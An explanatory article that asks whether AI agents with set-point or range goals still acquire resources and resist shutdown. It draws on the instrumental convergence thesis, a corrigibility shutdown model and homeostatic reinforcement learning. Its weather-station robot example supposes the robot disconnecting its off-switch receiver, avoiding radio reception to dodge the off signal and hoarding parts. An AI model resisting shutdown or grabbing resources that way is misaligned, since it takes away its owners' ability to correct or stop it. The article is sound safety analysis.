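# Do agents with several set points still acquire resources and resist shutdown?

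## The question and the terms it needs

A set-point agent tries to keep certain quantities close to target values, rather than make any of them as large as possible. Animals do this with body temperature, water and blood sugar, and a thermostat does it with room temperature. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety are interested in such agents because of a well-known argument that capable AI systems will gather resources and resist being switched off, almost whatever their goals. Set-point agents look like an exception because they can have enough of everything they want.

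Suppose the designers of a maintenance robot at an unstaffed weather station give it only three goals: keep its battery charge between 40 and 80 percent, keep the inside of its casing between 10 and 40 degrees Celsius, and keep between four and eight spare parts on a shelf. At noon on a mild day, the battery is at 65 percent, the casing is at 22 degrees, and the shelf holds six parts. All three readings are in range, but they don't determine what the robot does next. It might stand still until a reading leaves its range. It might also use the good weather to put up a second solar panel, or fetch a crate of parts from the depot down the road and store it behind the station, or disconnect the receiver that lets its owners switch it off by radio.

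### Set points, ranges and goals

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* for the processes by which a living body keeps its internal conditions steady while conditions outside it change. Billman (2020) points out in *Homeostasis* that Cannon deliberately used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the internal conditions may vary within limits. The basic mechanism is a loop in which a sensor measures a variable, a comparator checks the reading against the desired value, and any difference (the error) triggers an action that reduces it. In a heated room, the thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat is the comparator, and the furnace supplies the heat. Billman also describes a second mechanism, feedforward, in which the furnace starts as soon as somebody opens a window in winter, before the room cools. A robot that only reacts to errors has nothing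 to do while every variable is at its desired value, but one that also anticipates errors may still have plenty to do.

A set point is the target value in such a loop. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point*, a study of hemoglobin levels, defines it as a target or ideal level that the body defends. The paper contrasts this with a "balance point", where a level settles wherever opposing processes cancel out. For example, a pond can stay equally full all year because inflow happens to match evaporation. A steady level therefore doesn't prove that there is a set point. With an artificial agent, though, the designers will often know the target because they wrote it down.

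An acceptable range is a band of values within which the agent makes no correction. If the range runs from *l* to *u* and the current reading is *x*, the deviation is *l* − *x* below the band, *x* − *u* above it, and zero inside it. With a single set point *s*, the deviation is |*x* − *s*|, which is zero at exactly one value. Battery charge changes constantly, so a robot with a set point of 60 percent is almost never entirely satisfied, whereas a robot with a range of 40 to 80 percent can be satisfied for hours. Arguments about what satisfied agents do therefore apply more of the time to agents with ranges.

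Philosophers call what an agent wants for its own sake a final goal, and what it wants as a means to something else an instrumental goal. Keeping the battery in range is a final goal for the robot, and putting up a solar panel would be an instrumental one. Most machines would use spare parts only as a means, but here the designers have made the stock itself a final goal, so a robot that tops up its shelf from three parts to six is doing what they asked. The things to watch are those the robot pursues that no range covers. The ranges set upper limits of eight parts on the shelf and 80 percent charge, but these don't restrict how many solar panels the robot puts up or whether it holds the only key to the depot.

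The last term, corrigible, describes how an agent responds to correction by its owners. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, the agent must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety devices, such as an off switch, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes building only new agents that are corrigible too. A robot that stands idle while a technician switches it off meets the easiest of these requirements, but it might still fail to report a broken off switch.

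### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such a system will model its own workings and improve itself. It will clarify its goals, express them as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is), and come to act more like the rational agent of economic theory. It will protect its utility function from modification, its means of measuring utility from corruption, and itself from harm. It will also acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted these tendencies into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

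The usual example is a robot that wants to win at chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that a robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so it will rank any action that lets this happen very low and will act to prevent it. It will also want space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. In the later essay, the robot could use extra computing power to run its algorithms, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

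Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the word in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) because it suggests a felt pull of the kind that willpower sometimes resists. Most people find it useful to fill in a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to do so. "Instrumental goal" is also the better term here because "drive" has a different meaning in the study of animal motivation and of artificial agents modelled on animals, where it is a quantity that grows as the body's variables move away from their set points.

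Bostrom's version of the argument is the one that later writers usually quote. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there;
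- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, since a later self with other goals would no longer serve them;
- cognitive enhancement;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

The two lists overlap heavily but differ on rationality. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove every inconsistency in their preferences, because rivals could exploit any that remained. Bostrom saw no general reason for this, since an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. His view leaves more room for an agent to keep some of the inconsistencies its designers built into it.

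Both authors use examples of agents that want as much as possible of something, such as chess victories, paperclips or decimals of pi. These examples suit the argument because it always applies to them. However many games the chess robot has won, more hardware and more time would let it win others, and switching it off would prevent those wins. Omohundro's premise is that better outcomes can "usually" be achieved with more resources, and with an unbounded goal "usually" becomes very nearly "always". For an agent with three ranges to maintain, all of them satisfied, it is disputed whether more resources would usually lead to a better outcome.

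However, Bostrom did not think the thesis required unbounded goals. In a footnote, he considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to check again and again that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but if checking has no downside, an agent that maximises expected utility will continue because no other action would add more. He makes a similar point in the main text about an agent that cares only about a small volume of space. It would still have reason to harvest resources from outside, to compute better ways of running that volume and to build stronger defences around it.

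This is uncomfortably similar to the robot, whose goals cover only one battery, one casing and one shelf. But every action has a downside for the robot, while the paperclip agent by stipulation faces none. Checking the shelf again drains the battery, and hauling panels warms the casing. Bostrom also allows that expansion may often not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily acquire resources or turn them into something useful.

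### Acquisition, resistance and other people

To test any of this, one has to be able to tell from outside whether an agent is doing the things in question.

Here, an agent acquires resources when it holds or controls more than it needs to keep its variables in range under present conditions. If one solar panel is enough today, a second is surplus, even if it will be useful in winter. Having a surplus is often sensible. A robot can control parts without holding them, for example by changing the lock on the depot where they are stored.

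An agent resists shutdown when it spends effort to stop people from switching it off. Soares and colleagues model this formally. The agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Let *v*(*a*) be how well the agent does after a first action *a* if nobody presses the button, and let *p*(*a*) be the chance that somebody presses it. The agent's choice is suspicious if it prefers an action *b* to some default *a* when *v*(*b*) < *v*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) < *p*(*a*). The agent is then accepting a worse result if it keeps running in order to make it more likely that it keeps running.

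The robot could show this pattern. Suppose it can reach the depot by a short road or by a long one through a valley without radio reception. If it takes the short road on ordinary days and the long one on days when it expects the off signal, it is spending charge to stay on. Soares and colleagues warn that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making a helper program corrigible, and its programmers might find this so reassuring that they don't press the button.

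The word "more" also covers three separate questions: whether an agent would gain anything from further resources, how much it would bother to acquire, and whether it would take them at other people's expense. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of a means that agents are likely to pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that a means being useful doesn't show that agents will pursue it, and that their pursuing it doesn't show that they will go as far as disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank.

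For set-point agents, these questions can have different answers. The 32-paperclip agent gains something from one more check, but the gain soon becomes so small that a slight penalty for checking would make it stop. It does want more, then, but only very little. We also can't tell from the amount an agent wants who will get hurt. A robot could cover an empty desert with panels and harm nobody, while another that wanted a single extra battery might take it from the emergency transmitter in a mountain hut. Omohundro remarks that nothing in the chess robot's utility function gives a negative weight to murder, and the same is true of the weather station robot's three ranges. Thorstad's scruples about banks come from Thorstad's other goals, and a designer who wants the robot to have scruples must add them separately. Modest needs give an agent fewer occasions to do harm, but they don't determine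 what it does when one arises.

### The claim under test

Advocates of homeostatic goals for AI claim, roughly, that an agent whose only final goals are to keep several variables at set points or within ranges will stop once it has met them, and so has little reason to acquire more resources or resist shutdown. Having several variables is supposed to help because effort the agent puts into one is effort it can't put into the others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contains a more general version of this idea: agents have sets of final goals, and a means that serves one goal may not serve the set as a whole. The paperclip footnote supports saying "little" rather than "no" reason. The question is how strong the remaining reasons are compared with the drawbacks of acting on them.

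Four conditions could defeat the argument that an agent stops once its set points are met. One is that the set points may compete. Charging warms the battery and a trip to the depot drains it, so the three readings may never all be in range at once, and the agent would then never reach the point at which it is supposed to stop. Acquiring more resources might relieve the conflict.

Even when every reading is at its set point, an agent faces the risk of later deviations. The robot at noon has 65 percent charge and no guarantee of sun tomorrow. If it cares at all about tomorrow's deviations, a second solar panel or a crate of parts behind the station would reduce the loss it can expect.

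Set points can also change. Billman describes how the body regulates blood pressure around a higher operating point during exercise, so that heart rate and blood pressure rise together, whereas normally a rise in one would lower the other. If the robot's owners or its own experience can raise its minimum stock from four parts to twelve, a stock that is enough today may be far too small next month. An agent that foresees this change may start collecting parts early.

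Finally, the agent's behavior depends heavily on how it values its own shutdown. A robot that is switched off stops correcting deviations from its ranges, and its battery slowly runs down. Without changing the three ranges, its designers may have it count those later deviations in full, count nothing after the switch-off, or treat the off state as perfect satisfaction. Soares and colleagues proved for their model that the agent has an incentive to keep people away from the shutdown button if the shutdown outcome scores too low, and to make them press it if that outcome scores too high.

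## Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Whether the weather station robot has any use for a second solar panel depends partly on how its designers turn three readings into a reward it can learn from. The best-developed method comes from psychology. In 1943, the American Clark Hull proposed that a departure from the body's best state creates a need, that the need produces a drive, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces the drive. In this theory, a food pellet rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. Hull's drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it did not easily explain some facts. Animals eat and drink before they run short of anything. People work for money, which by itself relieves no bodily need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk to drink, but not for milk that goes straight into the stomach, although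 it feeds them just as well.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its algorithms specify how to pursue reward but not what counts as reward, and Hull's idea can fill that gap. Two neuroscientists, Keramati and Gutkin, combined the two theories in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011). Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) gave a fuller account, with simulations.

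### The drive function

The model describes the agent's internal state as a list of *N* numbers, *H* = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), one for each variable that the agent regulates. A second list, *H*\*, holds the set points. The drive is a single number that measures how far apart the two lists are:

*D*(*H*) = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + … + |*h*ₙ\* − *h*ₙ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

(The small *n* on each variable only marks the last item in the list; the *n* outside the bars is an exponent.) With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, we raise each deviation to the fourth power, add up the results and take the square root. If only one variable deviates, the drive is the square of its deviation, so a deviation of 2 gives a drive of 4 and a deviation of 3 gives 9. With *n* = *m* = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point.

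Each outcome *K* moves the internal state from *H* to *H* + *K*, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

If the robot's battery is 2 units low and every other variable is at its set point, a charge of 1 unit gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Staying exactly at the set points gives no reward.

The formula adds deviations in different units, so designers have to decide how many degrees of casing temperature matter as much as ten percent of charge. Keramati and Gutkin leave this to the choice of scale for each variable.

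### Why seeking reward keeps the agent stable

Although this definition rewards the agent for recovering, Keramati and Gutkin proved that the agent won't let its battery run down just to charge it again, as long as it discounts the future.

Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start, *D*₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. The agent's total discounted reward is

*R* = (*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

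Every drive after *D*₀ appears twice. *D*₁ counts −1 in the first bracket and +γ in the second, which makes −(1 − γ). *D*₂ counts −γ and then +γ², which makes −γ(1 − γ). Collecting all the terms gives

*R* = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the course of action with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later deviations. A drive-reduction agent, which gets a reward for each fall in its drive, therefore ranks its options in the same order as a deviation-penalty agent, which gets a penalty at each step for its current drive.

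Suppose the robot's battery starts 2 units low, and compare three things it could do:

| Course of action | Deviation at each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge at once | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3.90 | 4 |
| Wait a step, then charge | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 3.51 | 4 |
| Run down further, then charge | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 3.01 | 4 |

Running down further leads to a larger reward later, but the robot first receives a punishment of 5, and because later rewards are discounted, the gain never quite makes up for the loss.

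Keramati and Gutkin state the result for paths that end at the set point, where the last drive is zero. The result doesn't need this restriction, which would exclude a robot whose three readings can never all be right at once. If the agent runs indefinitely and its drive can't grow without limit, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. The term remains, however, if somebody switches the agent off while its drive is above zero. The proof also doesn't depend on the particular formula for *D*, so the equivalence still holds if designers use acceptable ranges and measure deviations from the edge of each range.

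### What happens without discounting

At γ = 1, all the drives between the first and the last cancel out, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever route the agent takes between them. As the last column of the table shows, the agent is indifferent between charging immediately and nearly running flat first. Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable, and offered this as an explanation of why they do. They also predict that an animal facing one event that reduces its drive and another that increases it will take the one that reduces it first, even if the net effect on its body is the same in either order.

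The journal's reviewers weren't convinced by the explanation. One pointed out that an animal can't raise its body temperature to 45 degrees and then bring it back to 37, because it would die, so discounting isn't needed to rule out that route. The reviewer thought the theory itself had created the problem it was solving, and that an unpredictable future was a more plausible reason to discount. In their published reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. They also added simulations in which 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point, with no prior learning, and never strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 trials. However, they found the same kind of limit with γ set to 0 and to 1, so the limit doesn't show that discounting is necessary. It seems to come from the way the agents learn, in small steps with a punishment for each step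 outward.

Drive-reduction agents need discounting because their reward is defined as a difference. A deviation-penalty agent with γ = 1 and a fixed period would count every drive in full and choose the calm route. The two kinds of agent are equivalent only when γ is below 1, and when γ is just below 1, a drive-reduction agent's rewards differ little between good and bad behavior. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the gap between the best and worst rows of the table from 0.89 to 0.09.

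There are still practical reasons to use the difference in drive as the reward. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards for simulated bodies and found that this one worked best. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), mentions a connection to reward shaping that may help explain this result. In reward shaping, designers give an agent extra rewards for progress so that it learns faster, and choose them so that they don't change which behavior is best. The fall in drive acts as this kind of progress reward.

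### How needs affect the value of an outcome

The exponents determine how the agent weighs one need against another and a sure thing against a gamble. Keramati and Gutkin require *n* > *m* > 1. (The 2011 paper has *m* > *n* > 2, but then, with a single unmet need, each further unit of deprivation would matter less than the one before, which is the opposite of what the paper is meant to explain. The 2025 review swaps the two letters.) With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, four effects follow for an agent below its set points.

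A larger dose of food gives the agent more reward. If the agent is 2 units short of food, one unit gives a reward of 3 and two units give a reward of 4. The same dose also gives more reward when the agent is more deprived. Going from 3 units short to 2 gives a reward of 5, while going from 1 unit short to none gives a reward of only 1. Both patterns fit experiments in which rats must press a lever more times for each successive reward. Rats keep pressing for longer when they are hungrier and when the rewards are larger.

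A badly neglected need makes meeting any other need less rewarding until the agent has dealt with it. Cutting a deviation from 2 to 1 earns a reward of 3 if the agent's other need is met. If the other variable is 3 units off, the drive only falls from √(16 + 81) to √(1 + 81), and the same improvement earns about 0.79. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

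The agent also avoids risk. If it is 2 units short, one guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 3, while a coin toss between two units and none gives 4 or 0, for an average of 2. In a simulation with two compartments that provided the same amount of energy on average, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. It is penalized less for frequent small deviations than for rare large ones, which gives it a motive to protect itself against shortages.

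Above the set point, the effect reverses and further intake is punished. For the agent that is 2 units short, doses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units earn 3, 4, 3, 0 and −5 respectively. This penalty for excess makes set-point agents look safe. Models that simply multiply outcome size by deprivation level lack it, because in those models a larger outcome always earns a hungry animal more.

But the agent stops in the right place only if it estimates the effects of outcomes correctly and gets no reward from anything else. To explain why the rats wouldn't run for milk in the stomach, Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate how much a food will reduce their drive from its taste and smell, long before they digest it. They cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck if the water went into their mouths, but not if it went directly into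 their stomachs. The total amount of water, by either route, determined when they had had enough. The animals therefore learn what to do from the estimate, but stop because of the water's real effect on their bodies.

Very tasty food can make an agent eat past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a fixed bonus *T* to the reward for each portion, whatever the agent's needs. When the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and a portion contains *K* units of food, the agent behaves exactly as if its set point were *T*/2*K* higher. In the simulation, it settled at a level above its real set point. Similarly, if a designer gave the robot a small bonus for each spare part it fetched, on top of the reward for reducing its drive, the robot would keep more parts than intended, though still a limited number.

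### Acting before anything is wrong

Hull's theory had no good explanation for animals that act before they have a deficit. The new version does, because its agents learn to value actions by all their consequences, including later ones. Keramati and Gutkin test this against a 1980 experiment on rats. Each day the experimenters presented a distinctive cue, injected the rats with ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and measured their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. On the first day it fell significantly, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. After several days of the cue alone, this response weakened, and ethanol cooled them more strongly again.

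In the simulation, an agent sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing, and the ethanol arrives an hour later in both cases. The agent values each choice by the discounted drive reductions over the following 24 hours. It gradually learns to warm itself because this keeps its temperature closer to normal over the whole period. When the ethanol doesn't arrive, the agent overheats, as the rats did. This is decent evidence that an agent can learn from drive reduction to move away from its set point on purpose. It is weaker evidence that rats learn this way, since Keramati and Gutkin gave the agent only two options and chose the shape of the warming response themselves.

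In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin work out how much preparation is best in a similar case. An animal at its normal temperature is warned that cold will soon lower its temperature by *l* degrees, and it can shiver beforehand to raise its temperature by *k* degrees. When γ is close to 1, the best choice is *k* = *l*/2. For example, if the cold will lower the animal's temperature by 2 degrees and the drive is the squared deviation, warming up by 1 degree beforehand gives a drive of 1 before the cold and 1 after, compared with 0 and then 4 if the animal does nothing.

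Warming up in advance is worthwhile only if the drive grows faster than the deviation. If the drive were proportional to the deviation, each degree of advance warming would add as much drive now as it prevented later, and discounting would favor doing nothing. With a suitable drive function, though, an agent can have reason to act even when every variable is at its set point.

An agent may also make things temporarily worse for reasons other than preparing for a disturbance. Yoshida and colleagues describe a "detour", in which the agent pushes one variable away from its set point to bring another back. They offer fever as an illustration. An infection sets off immune signals, the body raises its temperature, and the heat helps to clear the infection and return the signals to normal.

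To see how this can increase total reward, suppose an immune signal is 2 units off, so the drive is 4 (again with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2). A fever of 2 units raises the drive to about 5.7, but the drive falls to zero by the second step. Without the fever, the drive stays at 4 until the infection clears at the fourth step. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is about 3.4 with the fever and 2.9 without it. The robot's trip to the depot could be similar, since it drains the battery and warms the casing now but may prevent larger deviations later. An observer therefore can't conclude from worsening readings that the robot has stopped pursuing its set points.

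### Bodies that run down

In the basic equations, the internal state changes only when an outcome changes it. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent has to reach its set point only once and can then do nothing forever. The claim that satisfied agents stop is true of this agent, but only because nothing in its body runs down. Some of Keramati and Gutkin's own simulations, though, include a steady loss of energy.

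The 2021 paper builds such losses into the theory and lets time run continuously. The agent's state changes through its own bodily processes, its actions, the passage of time and chance, although the simulation leaves chance out. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. If *J* is the discounted drive added up over the agent's whole future, and *V* is its discounted future reward, integration by parts gives

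*V* = *D* + ln(γ) · *J*

Since ln(γ) is negative when γ is below 1, the agent maximizes reward by minimizing *J*, as in the version with separate steps. Discounting now depends on elapsed time rather than the number of actions. In the earlier version, a reward two actions away had the same weight whether the actions took a second or a day.

At each moment, the agent chooses the action that minimises its immediate drive plus the rate at which the action changes *J*. When every variable is at its set point, the immediate drive is zero, but different actions can still lead to very different values of *J*, as when a battery is full but slowly draining.

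A later paper, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), simulates an agent in a square with two resources, whose set points are 1 and 2. The agent starts with very little of either resource and learns to keep both near their set points. Its behavior levels off by about 14,000 iterations. Both papers define the drive as the straight-line distance between the agent's current levels and its set points. This simplifies the mathematics but loses some of the effects of the exponents. For example, if food is the agent's only unmet need, a unit of it earns the same reward however hungry the agent is.

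In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of control theory. An agent that knew everything about its body and surroundings would face an unusual optimal control problem, in which the objective depends only on the internal state while the actions mostly affect the outside world. On this view, the agent searches the world for the means to control its internal state. In practice, it may know a lot about its body but little about its surroundings, just as people in a strange town can predict when they will be hungry but not where they will find food. It must then divide its time between using the sources it knows and looking for others. For example, an agent that has just found water still has to explore for food.

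The basic theory keeps its set points fixed, although an extension used to model cocaine addiction adds allostasis. The basic theory also covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable. Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to extend it to novelty or company, and the review describes early attempts to extend it to social behavior and money.

### Where storage fits in

The theory explains much less about storing resources. In the 2021 simulation, the resources never run out or move, so the agent can always go back for more. It has no reason to build up a stock, and it can store resources only in its body.

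However, an agent can also hold a reserve in its body. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025) studied agents whose internal variables gradually decay and who are penalized both for deviations and for moving. When resources were sparse, the agents stocked up on one variable before they looked for others. The shivering example suggests why. If an agent expects to lose 2 units of water on a journey, it does better to leave with 1 unit too many and return 1 unit short than to leave at its set point and return 2 units short. The drive function limits such storage because it penalizes the excess for as long as the agent carries it.

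There is no such limit on what the agent keeps outside its body. A crate of parts behind the weather station is not one of the robot's three variables, so the drive is the same whether the crate holds ten parts or ten thousand. The crate can still have value for the robot, because reinforcement learning passes value back from a reward to whatever led to it. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why people work for money. A robot that once ran out of parts in a storm could likewise learn to value a full crate. How many parts it collects would then depend on the weather it expects, how much charge it uses to fetch them and how heavily it discounts the future, so the theory alone doesn't determine the number.

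Storage could also be a goal in itself. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, observe that bodies store energy and bank accounts store income, and criticize standard reinforcement learning for treating rewards as if they vanished on receipt. They suggest that people form set points for goals well beyond bodily needs, such as caching resources. A store with its own set point would have its own term in the drive function, and storing too much would count as a deviation. The robot's shelf, with its limit of eight parts, works roughly like this. An observer couldn't tell from a single trip to the depot whether storage was a goal in itself, because the two kinds of storage lead to different behavior only once the shelf is full.

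## The argument that a satisfied agent stops

Homeostatic reinforcement learning does not determine whether the weather station robot stores ten parts in its crate or ten thousand. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher who builds safety tests for artificial agents, gives general reasons to expect moderation. Pihlakas thinks the usual model of an AI, which maximizes one quantity forever, is a bad model of what people and animals need and is dangerous to build.

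### Pihlakas's premises

The argument starts from the fact that animals have several needs and must meet all of them. Eating twice the normal amount doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. An agent with needs like these can't put all its effort into one of them, because the others will soon be further from their targets and more urgent.

Pihlakas adds that too much is as dangerous as too little, and that excess harms the need it was supposed to serve. Drinking far too much water, for example, upsets the body's water balance. Pihlakas considers this stricter than "mild optimization", the idea that an AI should do a task reasonably well without straining for the last fraction of a percent, because a homeostatic agent avoids excess instead of merely not pursuing it.

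Pihlakas concludes that an agent whose needs are all met is "content to remain idle". If somebody asks it for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and doesn't look for tiny improvements. Even if it does something very harmful, the damage is less likely to spread to whole nations.

The last premise is that a satisfied agent has no strong incentive to stop people from giving it new targets, because each need has a best level and the agent never has an enormous amount to gain. To support this, Pihlakas also assumes that the agent expects its set points to change, which makes very long-range planning mostly pointless, and that its goals include being agreeable and not harming its operators. But a designer has to add these features, and could add them to a maximizer too. The weather station robot has neither. Pihlakas also hasn't tested the premise yet. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas,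 2024), a set of benchmarks revised in late 2025, lists corrigibility among the themes of future tests.

### The formula with two needs

Pihlakas proposes a simple reward, in which *x*ᵢ is the current reading of a variable, *s*ᵢ is its set point and *w*ᵢ is a weight for its importance:

reward = −[*w*₁(*s*₁ − *x*₁)² + *w*₂(*s*₂ − *x*₂)² + …]

The best possible reward is zero, which the agent gets when every variable is at its set point.

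Suppose the robot has set points of 60 percent for its battery and 25 degrees for its casing. The weights are 1 for charge and 4 for temperature, so one degree counts as much as two points of charge. The battery is at 40 percent and the casing is at 30 degrees. Every ten points of charge added warms the casing by one degree.

| Amount charged | Battery | Casing | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30° | −(400 + 100) = −500 |
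| 10 points | 50% | 31° | −(100 + 144) = −244 |
| 20 points | 60% | 32° | −(0 + 196) = −196 |
| 30 points | 70% | 33° | −(100 + 256) = −356 |

The first ten points of charge increase the reward by 256, and the next ten increase it by 48. Another ten reduce it by 160. The robot does best by charging about 17 points and stopping slightly short of its set point, because the casing is getting hot. If its reward were the percentage of charge minus four times the temperature, every ten points would increase the reward by 6, and the robot would charge to the limit.

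Squaring also makes one large deviation worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. With equal weights, two deviations of 10 give a total penalty of 200, while a single deviation of 20 gives 400. Pihlakas compares this with regression, where squaring the errors keeps a line from fitting some data points closely while lying far from the rest.

This is the drive function of Keramati and Gutkin with *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, apart from the weights and the minus sign, and an agent with this reward is a deviation-penalty agent. But Keramati and Gutkin required *m* to be above 1, so in their model a badly neglected need makes it less rewarding to meet any other. In Pihlakas's formula, cutting a shortage of charge from 20 points to 10 earns 300 whether the casing is at 25 degrees or 70. The robot attends to its worst need only because the next bit of effort usually earns most there.

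The formula is therefore a little weaker than the premise that the agent must meet all its needs. A surplus of one thing never makes up for a shortage of another, because the formula penalizes both. But the robot can still accept a warmer casing in exchange for more charge. A strict version would treat needs like left and right shoes, where extra right shoes are worth almost nothing without matching left ones. Pihlakas mentions this possibility for performance goals but hasn't built it into the benchmarks.

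### Which objectives make a surplus unwelcome

A set point is one of several ways to give an agent a notion of "enough", and writers on AI safety often discuss them together. The methods differ in what the agent does with more than it needs. The table shows what happens when the amount *x* of something rises from 10 units to 20.

| Objective | Formula | Effect of going from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
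| Set point of 10 | −(*x* − 10)² | Loses 100 |
| Range of 5 to 15 | Zero inside the range, minus the squared distance to the nearest edge outside it | Loses 25 |
| Utility capped at 10 | The smaller of *x* and 10 | No change |
| Satisficing threshold of 10 | Accept any option with *x* of at least 10 | Both options pass |
| Diminishing returns without a cap | ln(1 + *x*) | Gains about 0.65 |

Only the set point and the range give the agent a reason to avoid the extra ten units. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about agents with a single objective in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Designers sometimes try to restrain an agent by making its utility rise more slowly as it collects more reward. This can work when the agent has several objectives, because it turns to one of the others, but an agent with only one goes on maximizing it. Vamplew and colleagues therefore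 suggest a utility equal to minus the distance between the total reward and a target ω, so that utility falls once the reward passes the target. An agent that gathers resources alongside others would then have a reason to leave some for them.

#### Capped utility

As in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips, an agent with a capped goal gains nothing from a surplus, but it still gains from being more certain of reaching the goal. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with a 0.999 probability, and if it can always find a slightly more certain plan that takes slightly more energy, it will use all the energy it can get.

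Set points and ranges have this problem too. The penalty for excess stops an agent from overfilling its battery, but not from making ever more certain that the battery won't run low.

#### Satisficing

The idea of a satisficing threshold goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon gave two reasons for using such a simple division: a seller may get offers one at a time and have to answer each before seeing the next, and dividing offers into good enough and not good enough can approximate a utility with strongly diminishing returns. He was describing how people with limited knowledge and computing power choose. His seller stops because looking further is difficult,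 which might not be true for an AI system.

Simon's procedure is to find a set of satisfactory outcomes, then find an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. There may be no such action, or there may be many. Arbital considers a looser rule that lets an agent carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The agent may then paint one car pink and stop. But a plan that turns a whole galaxy into pink cars also passes, and so might a plan to build a second, unrestrained AI. The threshold allows the agent to stop but gives it no reason to, so what it does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

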